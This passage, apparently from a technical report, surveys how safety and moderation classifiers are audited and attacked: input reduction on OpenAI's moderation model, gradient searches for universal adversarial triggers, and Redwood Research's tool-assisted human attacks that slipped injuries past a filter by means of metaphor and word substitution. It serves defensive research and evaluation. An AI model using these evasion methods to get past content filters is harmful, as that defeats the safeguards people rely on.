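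Patches can interfere with one another and with the original classifier. On the marriage data, six of the seven patches lowered F1 when used alone, one of them to 49.4, because the gating head applied them to the wrong texts. All seven together raised F1, because the system uses only the best-fitting patch for each text, and the right patch usually ranked above the wrong ones. A developer should therefore test the whole set after every addition. The system also can't combine two patches on one text, and it slows down as patches are added.

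A patch suits a classifier that lacks a piece of knowledge, such as what "bomb" means in a restaurant review. It is a poor fit for the "movie" and "film" fault, because the developer wants both wordings to get the same label but cannot say in advance which label. Using the rule to augment the training data, or training the classifier directly to score paraphrases alike, handles that case better.

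Developers still write the patches by hand, but a language model can do part of the work. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) collects texts that belong to label A but that a classifier assigned to label B, along with a diagnosis of each error. It then prompts a language model to ignore one-off details, find recurring signals, and write an if-then rule to tell the two labels apart. These rules describe what belongs under a label, while the 2018 rules describe which edits should make no difference. A developer can read and correct the new rules before use, much as the 26 experts vetted the search-and-replace rules.

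## OpenAI's search for spurious features in its moderation classifier

Most of the attacks described so far come from researchers who trained a classifier in order to attack it. OpenAI ran checks on its own classifier before releasing it. The classifier is used in the Moderation API, a free service launched in 2022 that scores text for hate, violence and other harmful content. Other companies use the service to screen what their users write and what their chatbots reply. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier and looked for words that it wrongly relied on.

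The classifier is a small GPT-style language model with eight scorers on top, one for each category. Five of the categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for severe forms, which are sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

Harmful text is so rare in ordinary use that random sampling finds few examples. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The team therefore started with public datasets and text generated with GPT-3. It then used the classifier's own scores to pick which real prompts people should label, and this found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. But the public datasets also contained patterns unrelated to harm, and these patterns probably caused several of the faults described below.

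### Input reduction

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one and putting it back. Input reduction deletes words permanently, starting with the least important, to find how little text the classifier needs to give the same label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and stopped deleting words when the next deletion would change the label. Markov and colleagues ran it on their training texts and deleted tokens (words or pieces of words) until the score fell below 0.8.

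One hateful sentence in OpenAI's training data is "Why is it that all immigrants are repulsive?" With invented scores, its reduction might go like this:

| Remaining text | Hate score |
|---|---|
| Why is it that all immigrants are repulsive? | 0.97 |
| all immigrants are repulsive | 0.96 |
| all immigrants repulsive | 0.95 |
| all immigrants | 0.88 |
| immigrants | 0.61 |

Removing "repulsive", the insulting word, hardly changes the classifier's score. The shortest text that scores above the cut-off is "all immigrants", which is not hateful, so the classifier is relying on the wrong part of the sentence.

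Trying every possible deletion at every step would take about 8,500 queries for a 130-word text. Feng and colleagues used the gradient instead and found that this removed the same words as the full search.

In OpenAI's data, the average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9, the length of two or three words. Markov and colleagues compared these remaining words with keyword lists and results from other companies' moderation services, and inferred that about 97% of the key tokens were truly unsafe. The real figure may be somewhat lower, because if OpenAI's classifier and another service both wrongly treated "gay" as toxic, the comparison would count the word as unsafe. The method also requires texts that start with a high score, so it can find words that raise scores without good reason but reveals little about harmful texts that the classifier misses.

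Strange words left after an input is cut down are not always evidence of a spurious feature. Feng and colleagues cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", and a question-answering model still gave the right answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. They also reduced sentences from an inference task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did follow, people's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% after the reduction, though the model's answers had not changed. Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence. A model that hasn't been trained to have low confidence on fragments will give a confident answer to almost any fragment.

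An auditor can separate the two explanations by putting the leftover words into ordinary harmless sentences. If the score also rises there, the words really are a problem. Feng and colleagues also tried to correct the overconfidence by training models to give uncertain answers on reduced texts. After this training, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

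### Punctuation, hashtags and black cats

Markov and colleagues read the remaining 3% of key tokens themselves. Some were irrelevant symbols, such as the full stop, that raised the score. Others were almost as long as the original text, which suggested that the classifier had memorised the example. For a sexist slur with spaces between its letters, the key tokens were only "e s", the last two letters, so the classifier evidently handled misspelled or disguised words poorly.

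People at OpenAI also attacked each new version by hand before release, a practice known as red-teaming. They found that the "#" sign produced high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets containing only short tweets, so the sign was correlated with hate in the training data.

The red-teamers also found that words such as "black" raised the scores for hate and violence. The classifier had trouble distinguishing "I hate black people!", which it should flag, from the harmless "I hate black cats!" An earlier version had labelled the phrase "black women." hateful with high confidence.

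Input reduction would probably have missed the problem in the cat example. If it cuts a racist training text to a few words that include "black", a reviewer may well accept them as a fair summary. The fault becomes obvious only when someone thinks to test a harmless sentence with the same word.

### Training on a test suite

The phrase "all immigrants." also got a high hate score, and in this case Markov and colleagues could point to 21 training examples that contained it, 17 hateful and four safe. All 21 came from *HateCheck*, a published test suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed to expose weak points in hate speech classifiers.

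HateCheck tests 29 abilities, and its sentences often share most of their words. For example, "D3ath to all immigrants" tests whether a classifier can recognise disguised spelling, while "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" tests whether it can recognise a sentence that condemns violence. Repeating a phrase such as "all immigrants" is sensible in a test because it keeps everything else constant. But if the sentences are used as training data, a classifier can learn the repeated phrase instead of the difference being tested.

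Markov and colleagues call this a possible cause, and they don't report retraining the classifier without the 21 examples. The phrase could also have acquired its bad associations from the internet text used to train the underlying language model. But their explanation is plausible, and a developer can check such a count in minutes.

Training on the suite also spoils it as a test, because a classifier can pass by having memorized the sentences. Markov and colleagues note that handmade datasets of this kind are too small for training and better suited to evaluation. To train the same skills, a developer can write new sentences, with varied wording and a balance of labels for each phrase, and keep the published ones for testing. Likewise, the developer can train on some of the failures found in its own audits, but the regression test should use only the others.

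### Templates in which only the subject changes

To correct how the classifier handled racial terms, the team wrote templates that tended to produce hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the slot with a demographic group gives a hateful sentence, and filling it with an object such as "black blanket" gives a safe one. The two sentences differ only in the subject, so the classifier can't label both correctly by reacting to "selfish" or "black" alone.

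The team measured the result by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of the classifier's ranking. For example, if a classifier ranks four texts by hate score and the hateful ones come first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first hateful text and 2/3 at the second. The average precision is then 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

The table shows AUPRC on real OpenAI traffic as the training data grew, averaged over three training runs.

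| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Adding synthetic examples clearly improved the classifier's performance on hate, and then adding labelled text from real traffic improved it by more than twice as much. Performance on graphic violence fell with the synthetic examples, then rose when the labelled text was added.

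Markov and colleagues credit the contrast between subjects for the gain on hate, but they did not compare the templates with an equal number of ordinary synthetic examples. They also trained a second set of classifiers with a method that uses unlabelled traffic to make the classifier represent public and real texts in similar ways. This method alone raised AUPRC on hate from 0.417 to 0.491, and adding the synthetic examples then lowered it slightly, to 0.476. The templates may therefore have helped partly by making up for the gap between public data and real traffic, rather than through the contrast between subjects.

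The team also had a language model generate twice as many examples as the existing labelled training set contained, and assumed that each one matched its prompt, for example that a request for harmful text always produced harmful text. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found generated data useful, but mostly when real labels were scarce. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels do more harm once a developer has a large, carefully labelled set.

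Bias also remained: the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. The design of the templates may partly explain this. In the published example, every sentence that names a real group is hateful, so nothing in it teaches the classifier that naming a group can be harmless. The phrase "black blanket" gives "black" a harmless use, but few objects could be paired with "gay" in the same way. Neutral sentences such as "My neighbour is gay" would provide the missing examples. Markov and colleagues give no figures for bias before and after the repair, and AUPRC on ordinary traffic is a poor substitute, because it can rise while the classifier remains unfair to a group that few texts mention.

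### Words that change the label of any text

Input reduction takes words away to find those that are enough by themselves. The opposite test adds words, to find any that outweigh everything else in the text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a universal trigger, a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen label when it is added to any text at all. In symbols, they looked for the trigger t that minimises the average of

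L(target label, f(t; x))

over all texts x in a dataset, where f(t; x) is the classifier's output with t placed in front of x, and L is the loss, which is high when that output is far from the target label.

The search needs white-box access and works as follows:

1. Put a meaningless starting trigger, such as "the the the", in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
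3. For every word w in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if w replaced the current trigger word, using (e(w) − e(current word)) · g, where e gives a word's vector.
4. Substitute the word with the lowest estimate, and repeat with another batch until the trigger stops changing.

Step 3 uses the same straight-line approximation as the estimate of κ in MIT's audit, but averages over many texts because a trigger has to work on the whole dataset.

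The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes" for a film-review classifier. Adding those three words to the start of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from the search because adding "awful" to a review could legitimately change its label.

The effect was larger on inference models, which label a pair of sentences as entailment if the second follows from the first, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. It also reduced a third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%, although that model was not used in the search.

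### How word counts explained the triggers

To find out why the triggers worked, Wallace and colleagues went back to the training data and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The fraction equals the label's share among texts containing the word, divided by its share among all texts. PMI is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. For "all immigrants" in OpenAI's data, the hateful share is 17/21, or 0.81. If a tenth of all training texts were hateful, the fraction would be 8.1 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, would be 2.1.

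"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the inference data. "Sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" were also triggers for contradiction, and each ranked above at least 99% of words. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences probably reused the same few ideas.

Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and tried words with high PMI. Adding "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, and adding "naked" reduced it to 3.77%. These words are better evidence of a fault than "nobody", because "tv" contradicts almost nothing, while "nobody" might make some readers see a contradiction too.

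Counting words takes much less computation than attacking a model, but it can't replace the attack. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the ranking. With that adjustment, the 17 hateful and four safe examples of "all immigrants" would become 117 and 104, and the phrase would look almost balanced. Counts also don't explain every trigger. Some triggers that fooled models answering questions about a paragraph contained words that never occurred near the right answers in the data.

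The counts also don't explain why contradiction pairs were so much harder to flip, with accuracy falling by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when two sentences share many words. A trigger that is the same for every pair can't increase that overlap.

OpenAI doesn't mention a trigger search in its account, but its developers could run one on harmless texts to look for tokens that push the hate score over the decision threshold. The "#" sign is the kind of token this search should find. A search on hateful texts for tokens that push the classifier toward "safe" would cover the failures that input reduction can't find.

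More natural triggers are not always better for an audit. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) used grammar patterns and a language model to make triggers read like real phrases, and reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. But one of their phrases was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A favourable review that opens with those words is at best mixed, so many of the changed classifications may not be errors. Retraining on such triggers raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, but may also have taught the classifier to ignore honest opinions.

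### Keeping a word's meaning during training

Contrastive templates work only for words that someone already suspects. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy that doesn't need a list of such words. It starts from how training a pretrained language model to classify text changes which words the model places close together. Before this training, the nearest neighbours of "Canada" in RoBERTa were words such as "Spain" and "Australia". The model was then trained on online comments, where 94% of those mentioning Canada were toxic, and the neighbours came to include "hypocrisy" and "idiots". The classifier had learned to treat "Canada" much like an insult. "Gay" and "black" moved in the same direction.

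Their method, NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far the model can drift from its original state. The version that did best on the comments adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, and θᵢ⁰ is its value before training. The classifier can still learn the task, but the formula penalizes each change to a parameter, so training is less likely to alter how the model represents "Canada".

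Chew and colleagues tested this by planting a spurious feature. They filtered the comments so that every training text containing "people" was toxic, then measured accuracy on test comments with the same bias and on unfiltered comments containing the word.

| Training | Test with the same bias | Unfiltered comments with "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| All original parameters frozen | 75.3% | 70.3% |
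| Penalty on changes | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary, on unbiased data | 85.2% | 82.2% |

With ordinary training, the classifier did no better than chance on the unfiltered comments. The penalty recovered nearly all of the loss but lowered the score on the biased test by 1.7 points.

Chew and colleagues also used the change in a word's neighbours to detect spurious features that they had not planted. Human annotators agreed that five of the ten highest-ranked words on the comments were spurious, so a developer can use the ranking as a starting point but would need to check the words before acting on them. The penalty preserves whatever the language model learned before training, so it will not help if that model already associates "gay" with abuse.

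### The models that replaced the classifier

In September 2024 OpenAI released omni-moderation, a moderation model that is based on the language model GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the model improved results on an internal test in 40 languages by 42%, and that its scores better match the probability of a violation. OpenAI shut down the older, text-only models on October 27, 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page.

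OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is the most detailed public record of testing for the new model. It gives AUPRC for each category, from evaluations that date from the model's release in 2024. It links to the same public test data as the 2022 classifier's paper, so the two models can be roughly compared.

| Category | 2022 classifier | Omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
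| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

OpenAI has changed some of the category definitions, so small differences mean little. Still, the large gains are in violence, harassment and sexual content involving minors. There is no sign of a large gain in hate, where the 2022 checks found most of their spurious features.

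The document reports no input reduction, red-teaming or other adversarial test of omni-moderation, though OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. The document warns that the model may be biased towards certain groups and describes the contrastive templates as the remedy, but the only result it gives, the rise from 0.417 to 0.551, is for the earlier classifier. Outside developers can't tell from these documents whether "I hate black cats!" is still a problem, but they can test the sentence on the service for free.

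OpenAI has also released classifiers that read a written policy along with the text, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the larger one gave the correct label for every policy on 46.3% of test items, and a similar model that OpenAI uses internally did so on 52.2%. These figures measure how well the models apply several policies together, not whether particular words mislead them.

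OpenAI still recommends omni-moderation for general moderation in its current guide. It advises developers to treat the scores as one signal among others, and warns that those who set their own thresholds may need to adjust them when the underlying model changes. Developers can avoid an unannounced change by requesting the dated 2024 version by name, and can rerun their own tests before moving to a newer one.

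## Redwood Research's injury classifier and its human adversaries

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, made manual attacks its main method, whereas OpenAI used them as one check among several. Redwood paid contractors to write texts that fooled a classifier, gave them a tool that sped up their search, and measured how long each failure took to find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

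The classifier filtered the output of a language model that wrote stories. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the classifier scored the proposed sentence on whether it involved injury to a character. If the score was above the decision threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, for up to 100 attempts.

### Why a single miss counted as failure

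Redwood was preparing for AI systems that could do irreversible harm with one action, where missing one case in a thousand, a good rate for a spam filter, might be disastrous. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe but can check only tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system may produce hundreds of millions, so the classifier has to be right about texts that nobody will read. Redwood's announcement, *Redwood Research's current project*, set the goal of a classifier so good that no one could find a prompt on which the filtered system had a noticeable chance of describing an injury.

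Redwood Research used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. A missed injury harms nobody, people without special training can usually recognise an injury, and a small model can learn the task reasonably well. But no program can check the answer. Daniel Ziegler defended choosing a task without an automatic checker in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He argued that researchers who have such a checker may come to depend on it, for example by calling it far more often than anyone could consult a person.

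The definition of injury covered any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect.

### Three rounds of attack

The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, most of them fan fiction ending in a sentence written by the language model. About 10% of the excerpts contained an injury. The researchers then ran three rounds of attack. After each round, they added the new texts, labelled by humans, to the training data and retrained the classifier. Facebook researchers had earlier used repeated human attacks on a classifier for offensive language.

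| Round | How the texts arose | Training examples | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attacks | Contractors wrote them unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded the manual examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | Contractors edited violent excerpts with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors typed a story into a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit the story once its score fell below 0.05, if they believed it still described an injury. For the paraphrases, the researchers kept only versions the classifier accepted as harmless. People then labelled these, which is much quicker than writing new ones.

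The last column of the table matters more than the sizes. Multiplying the sizes by that column gives roughly 700 real misses from the manual attacks, 2,600 from the paraphrases and 3,000 from the tool. On a second reading, more than half of the manual texts did not clearly describe an injury, although their writers had thought they did.

The researchers removed one ordinary excerpt for every adversarial text they added, so that the classifiers they compared all trained on the same number of examples.

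### A word-level attack with a person judging the meaning

The tool did much of what TextFooler does. It used gradients to highlight the words most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, a second language model proposed substitutes that fit the context, and a menu ranked them by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could also insert suggested words or type their own changes.

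But TextFooler checks the meaning automatically, while here the contractor chose substitutes from the menu and could pass over any that lowered the score only because they removed the injury. Ziegler and colleagues give a timed example in which the attacker starts from text where a character expects to "search over a hundred bodies in that building alone".

| Time | Change | Injury score |
|---|---|---|
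| 3:27 | None | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested substitutes early in the story | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many more suggested substitutes | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause, written by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Suggested substitutes in the last sentence | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | A new ending, written by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggested substitutes | 0.0034 |
| 3:50 | A mixture of both | 0.002 |

Twice the score rose after the attacker wrote something by hand, and each time the suggested substitutes then brought it down further than before. But the meaning drifted. In a late version the character is "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which some readers would take as a simile rather than a report of deaths.

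Ziegler told Filan that his team had tried automatic attacks from the research literature and found many of them weak. The larger obstacle was that an automatic attack needs some way to check whether the altered text still describes an injury. If another model could check this, he said, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier. This argument is persuasive when the two models take about as much compute to run. But a developer could use a large, slow model as a judge during an audit and still need a small, fast one in the product.

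The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, rewarding it for texts on which two versions of the classifier disagreed. Often they disagreed because one version had wrongly flagged a harmless text, and the model's output also became repetitive. Automatic adversarial training like Yoo and Qi's avoids the first problem by assuming that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the label, but Redwood wanted to allow any change to the text.

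### Twice as long to find a failure

After the three rounds, contractors took about twice as long to find a text that fooled the classifier. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

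The tool largely offset the effect of the training. A contractor using it needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, not much longer than a contractor without it had needed to fool the baseline.

For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day, without saying which, and collected 14 days of work. Contractors clocked in and out, and the page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people checked each submission, and a third settled disagreements. The average is the total time spent on a classifier divided by the number of successful rewrites, so it includes time spent on failed attempts.

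The later classifiers also caught most of the texts that had fooled the earlier ones. Texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining faults were left over from before the training rather than caused by it.

### Two misses in 2,447

The classifiers were indistinguishable on ordinary text. The researchers labelled 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of those.

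Two misses are too few to measure an improvement. With that count, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. To reliably detect a halving of the miss rate, the researchers would have needed about 40 or 50 misses from the baseline. At two misses per 100,000 excerpts, they would have had to label more than two million excerpts.

A larger test might still have found no difference between the classifiers. When the researchers raised the threshold, each classifier missed many more injuries, which made differences easier to detect, but they still saw no meaningful one. Most likely, the training helped against texts like those the contractors wrote and did little for ordinary stories. Ziegler told Filan that in hindsight this was not very surprising.

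The miss rate on single sentences is also different from the failure rate of the whole system. If a story is in the middle of a sword fight, most of the proposed sentences may injure someone, so the system has to draw many times and the classifier gets many chances to slip. Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight:

w(x) = 1 / (share of proposals for story x that the classifier accepts)

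failure rate = (total weight of accepted injuries) / (total weight of all accepted sentences)

A story has a weight of 20 if only one proposal in 20 passes. By this estimate, the filtered system described an injury about once in 33,000 sentences with the baseline classifier and once in 45,000 with the final one, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Finding one failure by reading the baseline system's output at random would therefore mean reading about 33,000 sentences, while a contractor with the tool took 13 minutes to find one. The two methods don't find quite the same faults, because contractors could write sentences that the language model would seldom produce.

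### A threshold of 0.2%

Both classifiers missed so few injuries in ordinary text mainly because the researchers set a very low decision threshold. The final classifier blocked any sentence with a score above 0.0018. The score isn't a true probability, so a score of 0.0018 doesn't mean a 0.18% chance that the sentence contains an injury.

They chose the threshold by its effect on the stories. Contractors compared pairs of continuations and picked the better one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% would mean that filtering did no damage. The researchers took the lowest threshold at which they could be confident of staying above 48%, and then checked the choice on 5,000 new prompts:

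| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless text blocked | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual attacks | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With rewrites added | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The final classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this barely reduced quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways, and the system can sample another continuation when one is blocked. Ziegler conceded to Filan that such a strict threshold would probably not work for a task with fewer acceptable answers.

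A moderation service can't ask a user for a different comment when its classifier raises a false alarm. On Redwood's test data, the final classifier would have raised nearly ten false alarms for every injury it caught. Anthropic's current filter against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction operates under much tighter limits. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic.

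Lowering the threshold also doesn't improve the classifier's ability to recognize injuries. When Redwood's researchers later tested it on held-out tool-assisted rewrites at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of them harmless. They concluded that their 304-million-parameter model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

### Failures that the contractors did not find

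Most of the contractors' successful texts were borderline. In one that fooled the final classifier, a woman says something had looked easy the day before, and only the context suggests she means cutting someone's throat. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, reports that simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed. Its writers had more success with metaphor and with injuries the reader has to infer, for example when a character who must press a button to escape being crushed runs out of time.

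Labellers could mark a training text "Unsure", but a misunderstanding with the supplier removed that option for the test data. As a result, many doubtful texts were labelled "Yes" and counted as failures of the classifier.

Some blatant failures remained after adversarial training. One researcher, rating ten texts per classifier without knowing which classifier was which, found the later classifiers' texts somewhat less severe. But another member of the team, using the same tool for about an hour, produced a text that the classifier accepted even though a man's heart "exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a long, irrelevant clause about camouflaged ships. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to produce a similar death that the final classifier scored at 0.10%, well under its threshold.

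The contractors had followed their instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that was to make the injury so slight that it barely counted as one. Redwood's researchers later wrote that they should have rewarded severity instead. They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of tool-edited text, which would make it look more robust than it was. Because they had updated the classifier only once during the last round, contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked.

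Redwood revised its public claims, saying that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its goal, because random sampling still turned up failures and attacks still turned up blatant ones. It did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because its own choices might explain the weak result. Ziegler told Filan that he would now define the real catastrophe narrowly and train on a wider definition, to leave a margin of safety. Redwood had used the wide definition for both, so its classifier had no margin and the test was full of ambiguous cases.

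### Time to failure as a measure

Time to failure has an advantage over attack success rate when attackers can keep trying. Suppose that failures turn up at a steady average rate, one every m minutes. The chance of finding at least one within T minutes is then:

1 − e^(−T/m)

With Redwood's averages for tool users, the success rate depends heavily on how long each attacker gets:

| Time allowed | Baseline (m = 13) | Final classifier (m = 26) |
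|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 54% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 90% |
| 3 hours | almost 100% | 99.9% |

A three-hour audit would find that both classifiers fail practically every time, and would miss the doubling. Real attackers tire or learn, so they won't find failures at a perfectly steady rate, but success rates generally rise towards 100% as the number of tries grows.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly this can distort comparisons. They examine a study of attacks on a chatbot in which one method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The study took the best of 392 responses for the first method and a single response for the second. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

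Measuring time removes the arbitrary limit on tries, but the result still depends on several other things:

- **The attackers.** Redwood's contractors and its researchers found different kinds of failure with the same tool.
- **Their equipment.** The tool cut the time by about 35% to 40%.
- **The threshold.** Contractors needed a score below 0.05 in the training rounds and about 0.002 in the final test, which is much harder to reach.
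- **What counts as a failure.** A judge who accepts borderline injuries shortens the time.
- **What is already public.** The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two AI systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other, but for the 10-minute result they used a weakness that was already publicly known.

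The judging problem affects attack success rates just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

Researchers also measure time to failure differently. *Models in the Loop* (2021) uses the median time per text that fooled the model and passed a human check, while Redwood used the mean. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's filter and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report the 30 hours its finder took, which better indicates how long a skilled attacker needs. Redwood's method would give 1,736 hours, which better indicates how rarely testers succeed.

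An attacker's effort can also be measured in attempts instead of time. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had 40 people attack a language model, without telling them which setting of the model they faced, and counted how many attempts each violation took. But an attempt can take a few seconds or an afternoon. Measuring hours can also be inaccurate, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that testers may overstate their hours when they report their own. Redwood's clock, which stopped after five idle minutes, is more reliable than self-reporting.

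A strong classifier yields few failures to count, whichever unit a developer chooses. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to an older filter (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 queries to the new one (0.005 per thousand). With a single discovery, the new filter's true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the older filter's measured rate. Redwood's classifier was still easy to fool, so Redwood had enough failures to measure its doubling.

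## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining at Facebook

Three years before Redwood published its results, researchers at Facebook ran a similar cycle of human attack and retraining on a classifier for offensive messages. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) took the idea from secure programming contests. The researchers also trained a control classifier on the same number of new offensive messages, written by people who had no classifier to beat. This control helps separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of having more data.

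### How a round worked

The researchers first trained BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger met online.

Workers saw how the classifier had labeled each message after they sent it. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. In each of three rounds, once workers had produced 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the messages from every round so far. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest version.

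For the control, crowdworkers wrote 3,000 messages under the same instructions but with no classifier to beat. All the messages in both collections were offensive, so the researchers added nine safe messages for each offensive one, taken from friendly conversations between crowdworkers.

### The scores and the zeros

Dinan and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags).

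F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Test messages | Original | Control, all 3,000 messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
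| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Attacks from all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

On attacks from all three rounds, the final classifier scored 67.6 and the control scored 41.8. The final classifier caught 195 of the 300 offensive test messages, while the control caught 86. The control did fairly well on the first round's attacks but missed most of the later ones, so training on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages was a poor substitute for training on 3,000 attacks.

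The zeros result from how the researchers collected the messages. A message entered round 2 only if the classifier from round 1 had passed it as safe, so that classifier caught none of them. The final classifier has no zero because nobody ran a fourth round of the same kind against it. The zeros lower the overall scores of the earlier versions. A third of the test consists of messages chosen because they fooled the classifier from round 1, so its slightly lower score than the control (40.6 against 41.8) doesn't show that it is worse.

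The comparison between the final classifier and the control avoids this problem, since no attacker had targeted either. But it still favours the final classifier, because it had trained on other messages from the same three rounds.

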